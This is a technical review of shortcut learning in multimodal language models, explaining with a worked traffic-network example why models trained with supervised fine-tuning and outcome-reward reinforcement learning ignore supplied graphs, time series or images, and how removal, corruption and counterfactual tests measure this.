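# Shortcut learning in multimodal language models: why supplied structure is ignored and which training signals have been tried against it

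## Supplied structure, shortcuts and how use is tested

A multimodal language model is a language model that takes in something besides prose, such as an image, a molecule, a network or a set of measurements over time. Supplied structure is the non-prose information given with a question, such as the connections of a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges), the order of values in a time series or the bonds of a molecule. Researchers have repeatedly found shortcut learning in these models, meaning that the models can answer correctly while making little use of the supplied structure, because the training data contained an easier way to reach the same answers.

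Suppose a town measures traffic flow at five junctions and gives a model one series per junction, a map of one-way roads with travel times, and a question. The question, from *STReasoner* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is which source node caused the congestion at Node 2 at 9:00. The table gives made-up numbers for the rest of the example.

| Node | What its series shows | Where its road leads |
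|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rise at 8:40 | To Node 2, 20 minutes |
| 2 | Congestion at 9:00 | Out of the network |
| 3 | A modest surge at 8:20 | Out of the network |
| 4 | A modest surge at 8:20 | To Node 1, 20 minutes |
| 5 | The largest surge of the day, at 8:50 | To Node 2, 30 minutes |

Someone who uses the map works backwards from Node 2, which has roads leading to it from Node 5 and Node 1. The surge at Node 5 would not reach Node 2 until 9:20, which is too late. The rise at Node 1 reaches it at exactly 9:00, but Node 1 is only passing traffic on, because its rise comes 20 minutes after the surge at Node 4, which is the travel time between them. So the source is Node 4. Node 3 surged at the same time as Node 4 and can't be ruled out without the map.

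A simpler method is to pick the node with the most striking series, which gives Node 5. That answer is wrong here, but the method would score well on a set of questions where the source usually has the biggest surge. Another is to guess from the wording. If the accompanying text calls Node 4 a residential district and Node 2 the business district, anyone who knows about commuting will correctly answer Node 4 without using the map or the series.

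### What counts as a shortcut

The usual account of shortcut learning comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a network might learn into nested groups. Some of all possible rules fit the training examples, and some of those also work on new examples from the same source. This last group includes both the intended rule and the shortcuts, which perform differently only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

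Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes. Position and shape predicted the label equally well in the training images, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended feature.

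Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) define it more broadly for visual questions, as any pattern that makes the image redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. They distinguish knowledge from a model's earlier training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, from regularities in the test itself. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2".

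The wider definition suits supplied structure better because it does not require the rule to ever fail. Under this definition, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training or test data without using the information the task was meant to require. When a question depends on how several series are connected, answering from the shape or level of the individual series, as in picking Node 5, is a temporal shortcut.

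Grounding is the opposite of relying on a shortcut. An answer is grounded if it depends on the supplied structure in the way the task requires. Dependence alone is not enough, because a model that always named the first junction on the map's list of roads would depend on the map without its answers being grounded.

### The model's parts and its training

Petkar, K and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, write a graph-language model as three components. An encoder turns the graph into vectors, usually by mixing each node's vector with those of its neighbours. A projector, in their case a single linear map, converts these vectors to the size and format of the language model's own word vectors. The language model then receives one sequence and produces the answer:

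answer = LM( projector(encoder(graph, node)) ‖ text of the node ‖ question )

The sign ‖ means "joined end to end". Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. The projected vectors join the sequence as graph tokens. A series can enter in the same way through its own encoder. A graph can also enter as plain text, in a list of edges. Ni and colleagues combine the two methods by encoding the series and writing out the map as text.

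The formula does not require the answer to depend on its first slot, the graph tokens. If training produces weights under which these tokens have no effect, the language model will still produce fluent answers from the other two slots. Whether training produces such weights depends on the training signal.

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example questions with reference answers. Training raises the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The loss depends only on these probabilities, not on which part of the input the model used to predict the tokens. If the reference answer is "Node 4", a weight change that makes "Node 4" more likely because of the word "residential" lowers the loss just as well as one that makes it more likely because of the roads.

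Reinforcement learning often follows, and the standard method in this area is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of G answers, and a scoring rule gives each a reward r. The method then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

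This number is the advantage. In the basic version, every token of answer i gets the same advantage, and training makes those tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an answer's probability far in one update, and a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. This penalty compares two models on the same input, whereas some later methods use a KL divergence to compare the model's answers with and without the graph.

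If two of eight sampled answers to the traffic question are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If one right answer traces the roads and the other appeals to the morning commute, both get about +1.7 on every token, including the tokens that appeal to the commute. If all eight answers are right but rely on the commute, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

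The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions where the rewards vary little. A single right answer out of eight gets an advantage of about +2.6, compared with +1 when half the group is right. A lucky guess on a hard question is therefore strongly reinforced. Some later versions drop the division, but this also reduces learning from rare, genuine successes.

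This kind of reward is called an outcome reward because it depends on the final answer, and sometimes its format, but not on how the model reached it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the recipe famous, DeepSeek rewarded the first model with the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, and deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning. This worked extremely well for mathematics. GRPO does not require an outcome reward, and *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning. But the many later refinements rely mainly on the final outcome, according to the survey of related work in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Ni and colleagues object that such rewards leave a model free to exploit temporal patterns when it should be attributing causes across the map.

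### Removing, corrupting and changing the structure

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model is tracing the structure or guessing, so they change the input. In a removal test, they ask the same question without the structure and compare the answers. Without the map, a model that traces roads can no longer choose between Nodes 3 and 4, while a model that picks the tallest surge or goes by the wording will answer as before.

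Brown and colleagues made this comparison on a video model before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions in the style of VSI-Bench. Fine-tuning raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement does not seem to have depended on the video.

A removal test can mislead because inputs with a piece missing are unusual and because a model can guess correctly. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's behaviour on half an input may reflect its unfamiliarity with such inputs as much as any reliance on the missing half. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, includes a removal test in which GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, attempted each of 522 tasks three times without the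 images and videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of the passes were lucky guesses on two-option questions, and some of them would have looked like knowledge in a single run.

A corruption test partly addresses the first problem by keeping the input's form but corrupting its content. The experimenter rewires the roads at random, shuffles the values of a series, replaces them with their average, masks some of them, or swaps in the structure from another question. Elazar and colleagues swapped one half of paired inputs, such as the passage in a reading-comprehension task. Two halves from different examples almost never belong together, so the right answer becomes "no relation" or "unanswerable". Hand checks confirmed that the answer ought to change in 92 to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. They then counted how often a model changed its answer.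 With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate on the ordinary test but changed its answer less often after the swap.

Another approach is to examine the data with a blind model, which researchers train and test on the text only, to show how much is answerable without the structure. Testing a text-only model without this training can miss most of what the wording gives away. Brown and colleagues compared the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench with MMStar, a benchmark whose makers selected questions that need the image. Before training, a text-only model scored close to 25% on both. After training on other questions from the same benchmark, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

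But a blind model's score is limited evidence about the full model, because the two are different models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a strong blind score shows that a cue exists, but not that the full model uses it. A weak blind score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hid the answer in two code words, one in each half of the input, so that neither word alone revealed anything. Any blind model was stuck at chance, while a model with the whole input could get every answer right from the code words without understanding a sentence. The traffic equivalent would be a dataset in which the source is always the upstream node with the tallest surge. A text-only model would fail on it, but a model with the whole input could succeed without using the delays.

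The most demanding test changes the structure so that the right answer changes too. In the example, the experimenter removes the road from Node 4 to Node 1 and adds a 20-minute road from Node 3 to Node 1. The series and the wording stay the same, but the right answer is now Node 3. A model that relies on the wording still outputs Node 4, one that picks the tallest surge still outputs Node 5, and only tracing the roads gives Node 3.

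Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran the text version of this test. Their task was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a sentence is true, false or left open given a premise. On the main dataset, a blind model that never saw the premise reached 70% accuracy, against 91% for the full model. They then took examples likely to contain giveaways and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. The full model gave the new label in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but when the label changed from "left open" to "true" it did so in only 42%. Even so, the model was clearly using the premises, although it could have done without them on most of its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong blind score is only a warning sign.

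*Auditing Failure Attribution* applies the reverse of this test to models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves the suspected cue and keeps the right answer the same. In the traffic example, one could give Node 3 the largest surge without changing the roads, and a grounded model would still answer Node 4.

How to count the results matters as much as the choice of test. Here is an invented removal test on 100 traffic questions.

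| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right with the map, right without it | 40 |
| Right with the map, wrong without it | 20 |
| Wrong with the map, right without it | 20 |
| Wrong both times, with different answers | 12 |
| Wrong both times, with the same answer | 8 |

Between the two conditions, 52 of the 100 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at 60% because the gains and losses cancelled out. A reader given only the accuracy figure would wrongly conclude that the map made no difference. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, observed this kind of cancellation in real systems.

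The 52 changed answers are not evidence of grounding either. With the map, the model lost as many right answers as it gained, which is about what we would expect if adding the map only moved it from one plausible guess to another. Asking every question twice with identical input would show how many answers change by chance. If that number is also near 50, the 52 changes don't show that the map had any effect.

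Now suppose the experimenter takes the 60 questions that the model got right with the map and edits the roads so that each question has a new correct answer. The model gives the new answer to 15, repeats the old one on 25 and names a third node on 20. Only 15 of the 35 changed answers count in favour of grounding, and that number still has to be compared with the number that random switching would produce.

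### When ignoring the structure costs nothing

All these tests face the objection that the model may be right to ignore the structure. If the text already settles the answer, adding the structure does not change the probability of any answer, which means the structure carries no information about the answer conditional on the text. An ideal predictor can then ignore the structure without making more errors, so a removal test that finds no effect does not show that the model is at fault.

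Questions about supplied structure can often be answered without using it. In a text-attributed graph, each node carries text. In a network of papers linked by citations, for example, a paper's abstract often reveals its subject, so a question about the subject can be answered without the citations. Petkar and colleagues found that text alone was enough for several standard graph datasets, and that the connections alone were enough for others.

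The objection also applies when the text determines the structure and not just the answer. Suppose the prompt contains graph tokens for the road map and also lists the roads in words. A model that reads the list and traces the route is using the structure properly, but deleting the graph tokens will not change its answer. A model can also infer the map from the series if the lags between them leave only one possible layout. A removal test is therefore informative only if it removes every source of the information.

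I(answer; structure | text) = 0 describes a particular body of data, though, and a model may later be used on other data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how much this matters. It studies robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. The neglected input here is language and the easy cue is visual, but the same reasoning applies. In one set of tasks, a single scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction identified the right one. In another, every task had its own arrangement of objects, so the scene alone identified the task. Xie and Alanwar kept the scene and replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible there.

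A policy trained on scenes where the instruction was necessary carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials. The same architecture trained on scenes where the instruction was redundant did so in only 0 to 1% of trials, and performed the scene's usual task instead. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene showed the same pattern, so a general inability to follow instructions does not explain the failure. Ordinary use would not reveal this failure on the redundant tasks, because the policy still succeeded in 97 to 100% of trials when the instruction was replaced with gibberish.

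However, redundancy does not always make a policy ignore the instruction completely. π0.5, a second policy trained with a different recipe, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials on the redundant tasks, did the scene's own task in 30%, and completed neither in 42%.

So the objection is correct for data on which the redundancy holds, but it doesn't cover other data. To tell harmless neglect from a shortcut that will fail, we need questions that can be answered from the structure but no longer from the text alone. It is easy to forget that the structure must still determine an answer. Geirhos and colleagues list a well-defined intended solution among the requirements for a good test on shifted data, and randomly rewiring a road map can easily leave a question with no right answer.

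Comparing the full model with a blind model on such questions, with both trained on the original data, helps show whether the full model uses the structure. If only the blind model's accuracy drops, the full model was using the structure or could at least fall back on it. If both drop, the full model had learned the shortcut. If neither drops, the text is still enough to answer the new questions, and ignoring the structure does no harm for now.

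Brown and colleagues offer a partial example of the comparison, using a filtered version of an existing test rather than a new one. They removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The fine-tuned video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the scores with and without video therefore widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The video helped the model more than the original test showed, but the model was worse at questions that need the video than its original score suggested.

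A model may do worse on an edited map only because the edit looks unfamiliar. As a control, the experimenter should also test edits that don't change the right answer, such as renumbering the junctions or listing the roads in a different order. If accuracy falls just as far with these edits, the model is brittle, but the drop is little evidence of whether it uses the connections.

How much a failure on edited data matters depends on how often the redundancy breaks in practice. For traffic it breaks very often. A closed road, for example, changes the answer without changing the district names or the morning rush.

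## Why ordinary training favours shortcuts

A road closure exposes a model that relies on district names, but a training set may contain very few closures. Suppose it has 100 traffic questions, each with two candidate sources. In 90 of them, only the true source is called residential, so the wording is enough to identify it. In the other 10, both candidates have the same description, so the wording doesn't help. A model that used the map would answer all 100 correctly, but ordinary training is likely to teach a model to use the wording first, as a very small model can show.

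### How an easy cue gets ahead

Reduce the model to two weights, one for the wording and one for the map. It multiplies each cue by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability p for the right answer. SFT minimises −log p, and one training step changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − p) × strength of the cue

summed over the questions. The first factor is the error still left on a question. The second is how strongly the cue shows up in the numbers that reach the weight. Let the wording have strength 1 and the map only 0.1, since the language model has already read a great deal about residential districts, while the vectors that stand for the roads are new to it.

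Both weights start at zero, and p is 0.5 for every question. The first step changes the wording's weight by 90 × 0.5 × 1 = 45 units and the map's by 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5. Each cue's strength counts again when the model multiplies the cue by its new weight, so the wording now adds 45 units to the sum and the map adds 0.5. The wording adds 90 times as much as the map, although it settles fewer questions.

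As the weight on the wording grows, the error on the 90 questions shrinks, which weakens the training signal for learning the map. The table shows the sum of 1 − p over the questions, leaving out the map's contribution, which is still small at that point.

| | At the start | Wording fitted, no clue in the other 10 | Wording fitted, wrong clue in the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 questions | 45 | 0.9 | 9 |
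| The other 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| All 100 | 50 | 5.9 | 18 |

The middle column assumes that p has reached 0.99 on the 90 questions. The total has fallen by 88%, and 85% of what remains comes from the 10 questions whose answers can't be determined from the wording.

In the last column, the cue points to the wrong node in the other 10 questions. A model using only the wording then does best by giving the node the cue suggests a probability of 0.9 on every question. Each exception has nine times the error of an ordinary question, but there are one-ninth as many exceptions, so the two groups contribute equally to the total error. A cue that is sometimes wrong therefore leaves about three times as much pressure to learn the map as one that is sometimes missing but never wrong.

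The pressure to learn the map never reaches zero, so this toy model would eventually learn it. A real training run may stop long before then, and a large model can also remove the last errors by memorising the 10 questions.

### From simplicity bias to competing inputs

Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules first, had found by 2020 that networks favour features with a linear relationship to the label over features that need a nonlinear transformation. In 2021 Pezeshki and colleagues analysed gradient starvation, in which a network that minimises cross-entropy learns some predictive features but not others. The fall from 50 to 5.9 is a small example of gradient starvation.

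Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of a feature's strength combined how well it predicts the label with how easy it is to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, calling them predictivity and availability. They generated artificial datasets with two features, one that gave the right label 90% of the time and one that did so only 85% of the time, and amplified the second 64-fold to make it easier to extract. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would give the 85% feature some weight, but the networks relied on it more than that, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree. In a version with images, a standard image classifier favoured the colour of the larger of two shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

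Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that wide two-layer networks have this bias with a common nonlinearity but not without it. The two-weight model above is linear, so it explains why the wording is learned first but not why the preference for it should last. Language models are deep and nonlinear, so a lasting bias is plausible, but Hermann and colleagues' experiments used small classifiers, not language models being fine-tuned.

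*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature and argues that any definition has to compare one feature with another. For traffic questions, district names could then be a strong shortcut when the map is given as unfamiliar graph tokens and a weaker one when it is given as a readable list of roads.

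When the cues come through separate encoders, there is a further effect called modality competition. By the chain rule, the training signal that reaches a graph encoder is a product of three factors:

error at the output × effect of the graph tokens on the output × effect of the encoder's weights on the graph tokens

All the encoders share the first factor, so once the text has removed most of the error, the graph encoder has little left to learn from. The second factor is close to zero if the language model barely uses the graph tokens. The encoder then hardly improves, so its output stays uninformative and the language model gains little from using it. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes the same imbalance in models that judge sentiment from several inputs. It also cites a theoretical result that joint training can pass through a temporary phase of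 learning from only one modality. The bias from this phase persists, and rescaling the gradients can't fully correct it.

Language models start out much better at using text than images. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), models that trained longer on language alone before training on images directed less attention to the image and relied more on the surrounding text.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, offer a similar explanation for why a language model that judges a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face relies too heavily on the words. Its decoder learned from text first, text carries most of the training signal, and voice and face arrive only as projected features. Across four datasets, the model was right in 90 to 98% of cases when all the inputs agreed, but in only 17 to 59% when the words pointed the wrong way. The same model got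 63 to 87% of those misleading cases right when the words were removed. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers selected cases in which the words mislead and the voice or face does not, but it still shows that the model could extract the evidence it failed to use. On one of the datasets, they tried five language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and found no consistent improvement with size, though all five are very small by current standards.

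Shortcuts don't necessarily explain most correct answers. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) gave 14 models the text of four-option questions without the images and sound. The models scored 9 to 23 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points above it when they also had the images and sound. Text alone therefore accounts for about a third of the advantage over guessing, although this test can't detect shortcuts in the images and sound.

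### Which tokens the loss comes from

The two-weight model gives one answer per question, but SFT averages the loss over every token of the reference answer, and most of those tokens can be ordinary prose. In "The congestion began with a surge at Node 4", only the "4" depends on the map.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) illustrate this imbalance in *TimeSense* with a model that answers questions about time series. The textual parts of the reference answer in their illustration contribute significantly more to the loss than the numerical tokens that reflect the series. They conclude that text supervision gradually leads the model to ignore the series, and they add a loss for reconstructing it. Their illustration does not establish how the loss divides over a whole training set.

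Tokens can also account for a large share of the loss while contributing little to learning. Suppose half of the reference answers use "began with" and the other half use "came from", and nothing in the input indicates which. A model that gives each phrase a probability of 0.5 will have a loss of 0.69 at that position for as long as training continues. The updates from the two phrasings cancel out, so the average gradient there is zero and these tokens only add noise to training.

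A low loss on the numerical tokens is also ambiguous, because the model could have read the series or inferred the number from the text before it. If the model already gives the right number a probability of 99.6%, for example, the loss is only 0.004 in either case, which leaves almost nothing to learn from that token. A removal test that compares the loss on these tokens with and without the series would help to distinguish the two cases.

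### What the graph adds to the next word

In *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more formally that text supervision aligns graphs with language only implicitly, and so biases models towards text. They use mutual information, I(x; G), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about x from knowing G. Here x is the next word of the answer, G is the language model's internal state at the graph tokens, and T is its internal state at the preceding text tokens.

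G and T together provide a certain amount of information about x, and there are two ways to add it up. We can count what T provides and then what G adds, or start with G and then add T:

I(x; G, T) = I(x; T) + I(x; G | T)

I(x; G, T) = I(x; G) + I(x; T | G)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives the identity of Zhang and colleagues:

I(x; G | T) = I(x; G) + I(x; T | G) − I(x; T)

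The left-hand side is how much the graph tokens help predict the next word when the text is already known. The first term on the right is how much the graph tokens help on their own, which Zhang and colleagues call graph-text alignment. The second is how much the text helps when the graph is already known, and the last is how much the text helps on its own.

In the traffic example, let x be the answer, G the map and T the wording. If both nodes are equally likely to be the source, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. The map removes all of it, so I(x; G) = 1. The wording removes all of it in 90 of 100 questions, so I(x; T) = 0.9. Once the map is known, the wording adds nothing, so I(x; T | G) = 0. The map therefore adds 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1 bits to what the wording provides.

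Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text loss mainly optimises the second term on the right, the dependence on text, while nothing explicitly optimises the first. The identity can't support this conclusion, because it holds for any three variables. Swapping G and T gives an equally valid identity for what the text adds to the graph, and the same reasoning would imply that training neglects the text.

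Their own proof points the other way. They show that the loss can't fall below the uncertainty about x that remains given both G and T, which is

H(x | G, T) = H(x | T) − I(x; G | T)

where H(x | T) is the uncertainty that remains given the text alone. They treat H(x | T) as fixed by the data, and state that minimising the remaining uncertainty is then equivalent to maximising I(x; G | T). But this is the left-hand side of their identity, the contribution of the graph tokens that they say training should increase.

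When T and G are the inputs themselves rather than the model's internal states, H(x | T) is fixed, and a model that ignores the graph has an average loss of at least that amount. A model that makes ideal use of both inputs has an average loss lower than H(x | T) by I(x; G | T). In the example, ignoring the map adds 0.1 bits per question to the loss, so the model would have to use the map to minimise the text loss perfectly. But fitting the wording removes the first 0.9 bits, and using the map can remove only the remaining 0.1.

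For the internal states, H(x | T) is not fixed, because training changes T. A low I(x; G | T) also doesn't show that the model ignored the graph. The graph tokens come before the text, so the text states can take in information from them. By the end of the question, the state at a text token may already encode that the source is Node 4. If it does, the graph tokens add nothing further, and I(x; G | T) is zero even though the model has used them properly.

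The identity leads to neglect of the graph only if the model first learns what the text provides and then stops learning, or nearly stops, before it has learned what only the graph provides. The work on availability and modality competition makes this plausible for graph-language models, but whether it is true of a particular model has to be tested.

### When only the final answer earns a reward

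An outcome reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the model traced it or guessed it. Over many answers, the reward can still favour tracing, because a method that is right more often receives more reward.

On one of the 10 questions where the wording is no help, the model might sample eight answers with GRPO, one that traces the roads correctly and seven that are guesses, four of them right. Each of the five right answers gets an advantage of +0.77, so the four lucky guesses together get four times as much positive credit as the traced answer. But each of the three wrong guesses gets −1.29, so the advantages of the seven guesses add up to −0.77. On balance, training makes tracing more likely and guessing less likely.

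This works only if the model can already trace well. On the other 90 questions, an answer based on the wording is always right. If seven answers use the wording and the eighth comes from a failed attempt to trace the roads, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.6. If the attempt succeeds, all eight answers are right and there is no training signal. A model that is still bad at tracing will often be penalised heavily for trying, and may stop tracing before it gets good at it.

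In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (ACL 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues attempt a general theory. They divide the useful content of a question into a causal feature C, the reasoning that leads to the answer, and a shortcut feature S, which predicts the answer only in the training data. They assume that, on the training data, the reward R is independent of C once S is known, and that S takes far fewer examples to learn than C. Their first theorem states that outcome-based training "admits" a solution that earns near-maximal reward and contains no information about C beyond what S provides.

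Training may not find such a solution even though it exists. A model that had learned both features would earn the same reward, and only the second assumption favours the shortcut. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may weaken when the proper reasoning is simple or the shortcut is hard to learn. They also define ease of learning for a network that starts from random weights. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a trained model, for which the order of difficulty could be different.

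The first assumption is also strict. It fails in the traffic example because 10 questions can be answered from the map but not from the wording, and these are the questions on which tracing earns more reward than guessing. It would hold exactly if all 100 could be answered from the wording. The argument also applies to SFT on answers alone, without rewards, if the shortcut predicts the correct answer equally well.

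The experiments test the theory on 472 mathematics problems, first in their original form and then with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication. The shortcut is to apply the usual rule from memory. The experiments compare outcome supervision with process supervision, which scores each step of the reasoning.

| Model | Supervision | Usual rules (% right) | Changed rules (% right) |
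|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Process supervision clearly helped with the changed rules. But the comparison doesn't include a model from before this training, so the outcome reward may have created the weakness or only failed to remove it. The shortcut also came from earlier training, whereas the theorem is about a regularity in the questions used for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues note that the gap between the two tests was 29.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 35.6 for the larger one, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. However, the larger model did better on both tests, and both models kept about 55% of their accuracy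 when the rules changed.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) provides more direct evidence from multimodal models that answer questions about sound while also seeing an image. In a normal video, someone playing the cello is visible while a cello is audible, so an answer based on the image earns the same reward as one based on the sound. Ma and Lin took pairs of clips with different answers, tested all four combinations of image and sound, and measured how far swapping the image or the sound shifted the model's preference between the two answers. The image's share of the combined effect should be zero for a question about sound, but it was close to one half, both after SFT and in a model also trained with reinforcement learning. When they ran GRPO with rewards only for accuracy and format, the effect of the image grew about twice as much as that of the sound.

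Reinforcement learning does not always increase reliance on the easier input. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared accuracy on diagrams with accuracy on written descriptions of the same content. After strong text-based SFT, multimodal reinforcement learning mainly improved perception. This is compatible with the traffic example if the model already reasoned well and many of its remaining errors came from misreading the diagrams, because reading them better would earn more reward.

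Ma and Lin also tested whether the model relied on the image because image and sound matched in the training data. They trained a model on all four combinations of image and sound from each pair and took the correct answer from the sound, so the image no longer predicted the answer. On held-out questions, the image's share of the effect fell by 60%. Hiding one input at random during training was much less effective, which makes sense because a missing image never contradicts the sound. Mixing the swapped clips into the data for reinforcement learning reduced the image's share by less than a tenth as much as training on them directly.

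## How series and graphs enter the model and compete for attention

The form of a cue affects how easily a language model can pick it up. A road map, for example, can be supplied as a list of roads, a picture or a few vectors, and each form loses some of the information.

### Writing everything out

The simplest method is to write the input as text. The flow at Node 1 becomes "310, 305, 320, 640". The map becomes an edge list, "(4, 1), (1, 2), (5, 2)", or an adjacency list of each node's neighbours, "4: [1], 1: [2], 5: [2]". Text can keep every value and road exactly, and the language model can already process it.

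The main drawback of writing a series as text is its length. *MedTsLLM* (2024) points out that tokenizers cover only one to three digits at a time, so a precise number takes several tokens. *KairosVL* (2026) describes tests on commercial models in which a few hours of readings, taken every half minute, used a prohibitive number of tokens. The models also tended to copy long stretches of data into their reasoning.

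The survey *Graph2text or Graph2token* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with graphs. A graph's nodes have no inherent order, so writing them out as text imposes one that means nothing. The format of the list also matters. Adjacency lists worked best of the formats that *Which Modality should I use* (2023) compared for classifying nodes. One encoding in *Talk like a Graph* (2023) named the nodes after *Game of Thrones* characters and called the edges friendships. Such names could create another shortcut, since a model may already know which characters are friends.

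### Drawing or encoding a series

A line plot is much more compact. *KairosVL* uses about 1,500 tokens for a large, high-resolution plot, and *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses 230 for a smaller one. The axis preserves the scale, but the model loses precision because it has to estimate values from the height of the line.

Zisling and colleagues supplement the plot of a series with a second picture, made by cutting the series into overlapping windows, placing them side by side as columns and rescaling the values to between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to the series or multiplying it by a positive number leaves this picture unchanged, so it shows the shape of the series but not its level. A model given both pictures scored 53.2% on a benchmark of time-series questions, about 8 points more than with the plot alone. The improvement came from reasoning, prediction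 and decision-making, while basic perception barely changed.

Other systems pass the series through its own encoder. *OpenTSLM* (2025) divides a series of L values into L/p patches of p values each. *TsLLM* (2025) uses patches of 32 values, so a day of traffic readings at one-minute intervals becomes 45 tokens. Shorter patches would lengthen the input but keep more detail, such as a brief surge that longer patches could lose.

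*ChatTS* (2024) inserts the encoded patches into the text of the prompt at the position of each series. It first rescales each series to between 0 and 1 and writes the offset and scaling factor into the prompt as text. If the flow at a junction ranges from 200 to 1,000 vehicles an hour, the text gives an offset of 200 and a scale of 800. This preserves the level, but the maximum can then be computed from the text alone, as 200 + 800. The paper's own example of a numerical question is about the maximum CPU utilisation. In the traffic example, the scaling factors would show which junction had the widest range that day, which may be enough to pick Node 5 without using any series.

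ChatTS tested whether its encoder was useful by training the same base model on the same data with the series written as text. The text version did significantly worse overall and could answer almost no questions about several series at once, although it was better at describing noise. So the encoder made the series easier to use. Ni and colleagues compare text, image and encoder input for STReasoner.

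### Turning a graph into tokens

*GraphGPT* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph neural network as the encoder and gives the language model one graph token per node. The tokens are compact, but mixing each node's vector with those of its neighbours can obscure what each node contributed. If the network averages the neighbours' vectors, one large surge and one small one can look the same as two medium ones. The prompt for classifying a node also includes that node's text, which gives the model an easier source of information than the graph tokens.

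Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLaGA*, do without a graph neural network and lay the nodes out in a fixed order. In their example, node A has the neighbours B, C and D, and the template leaves room for three neighbours per node:

A, B, C, D, A, G, blank, A, blank, blank, A, E, F

A is followed by its three neighbours, B, C and D. The next three places are for B's neighbours, the three after that for C's, and the last three for D's. Each place holds a vector for the node's text joined to a vector for its position in the template. The order therefore encodes the connections, but A appears four times, and an edge between E and F would not appear at all. LLaGA uses ten neighbours per node in practice, so a two-step neighbourhood takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 places. If a node has more than ten neighbours, the system samples ten at random.

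A second LLaGA template uses one vector per distance: one for the node, one for the average of its neighbours, one for the average of their neighbours, and so on. It covers a wider area of the graph in far fewer tokens but no longer identifies individual neighbours.

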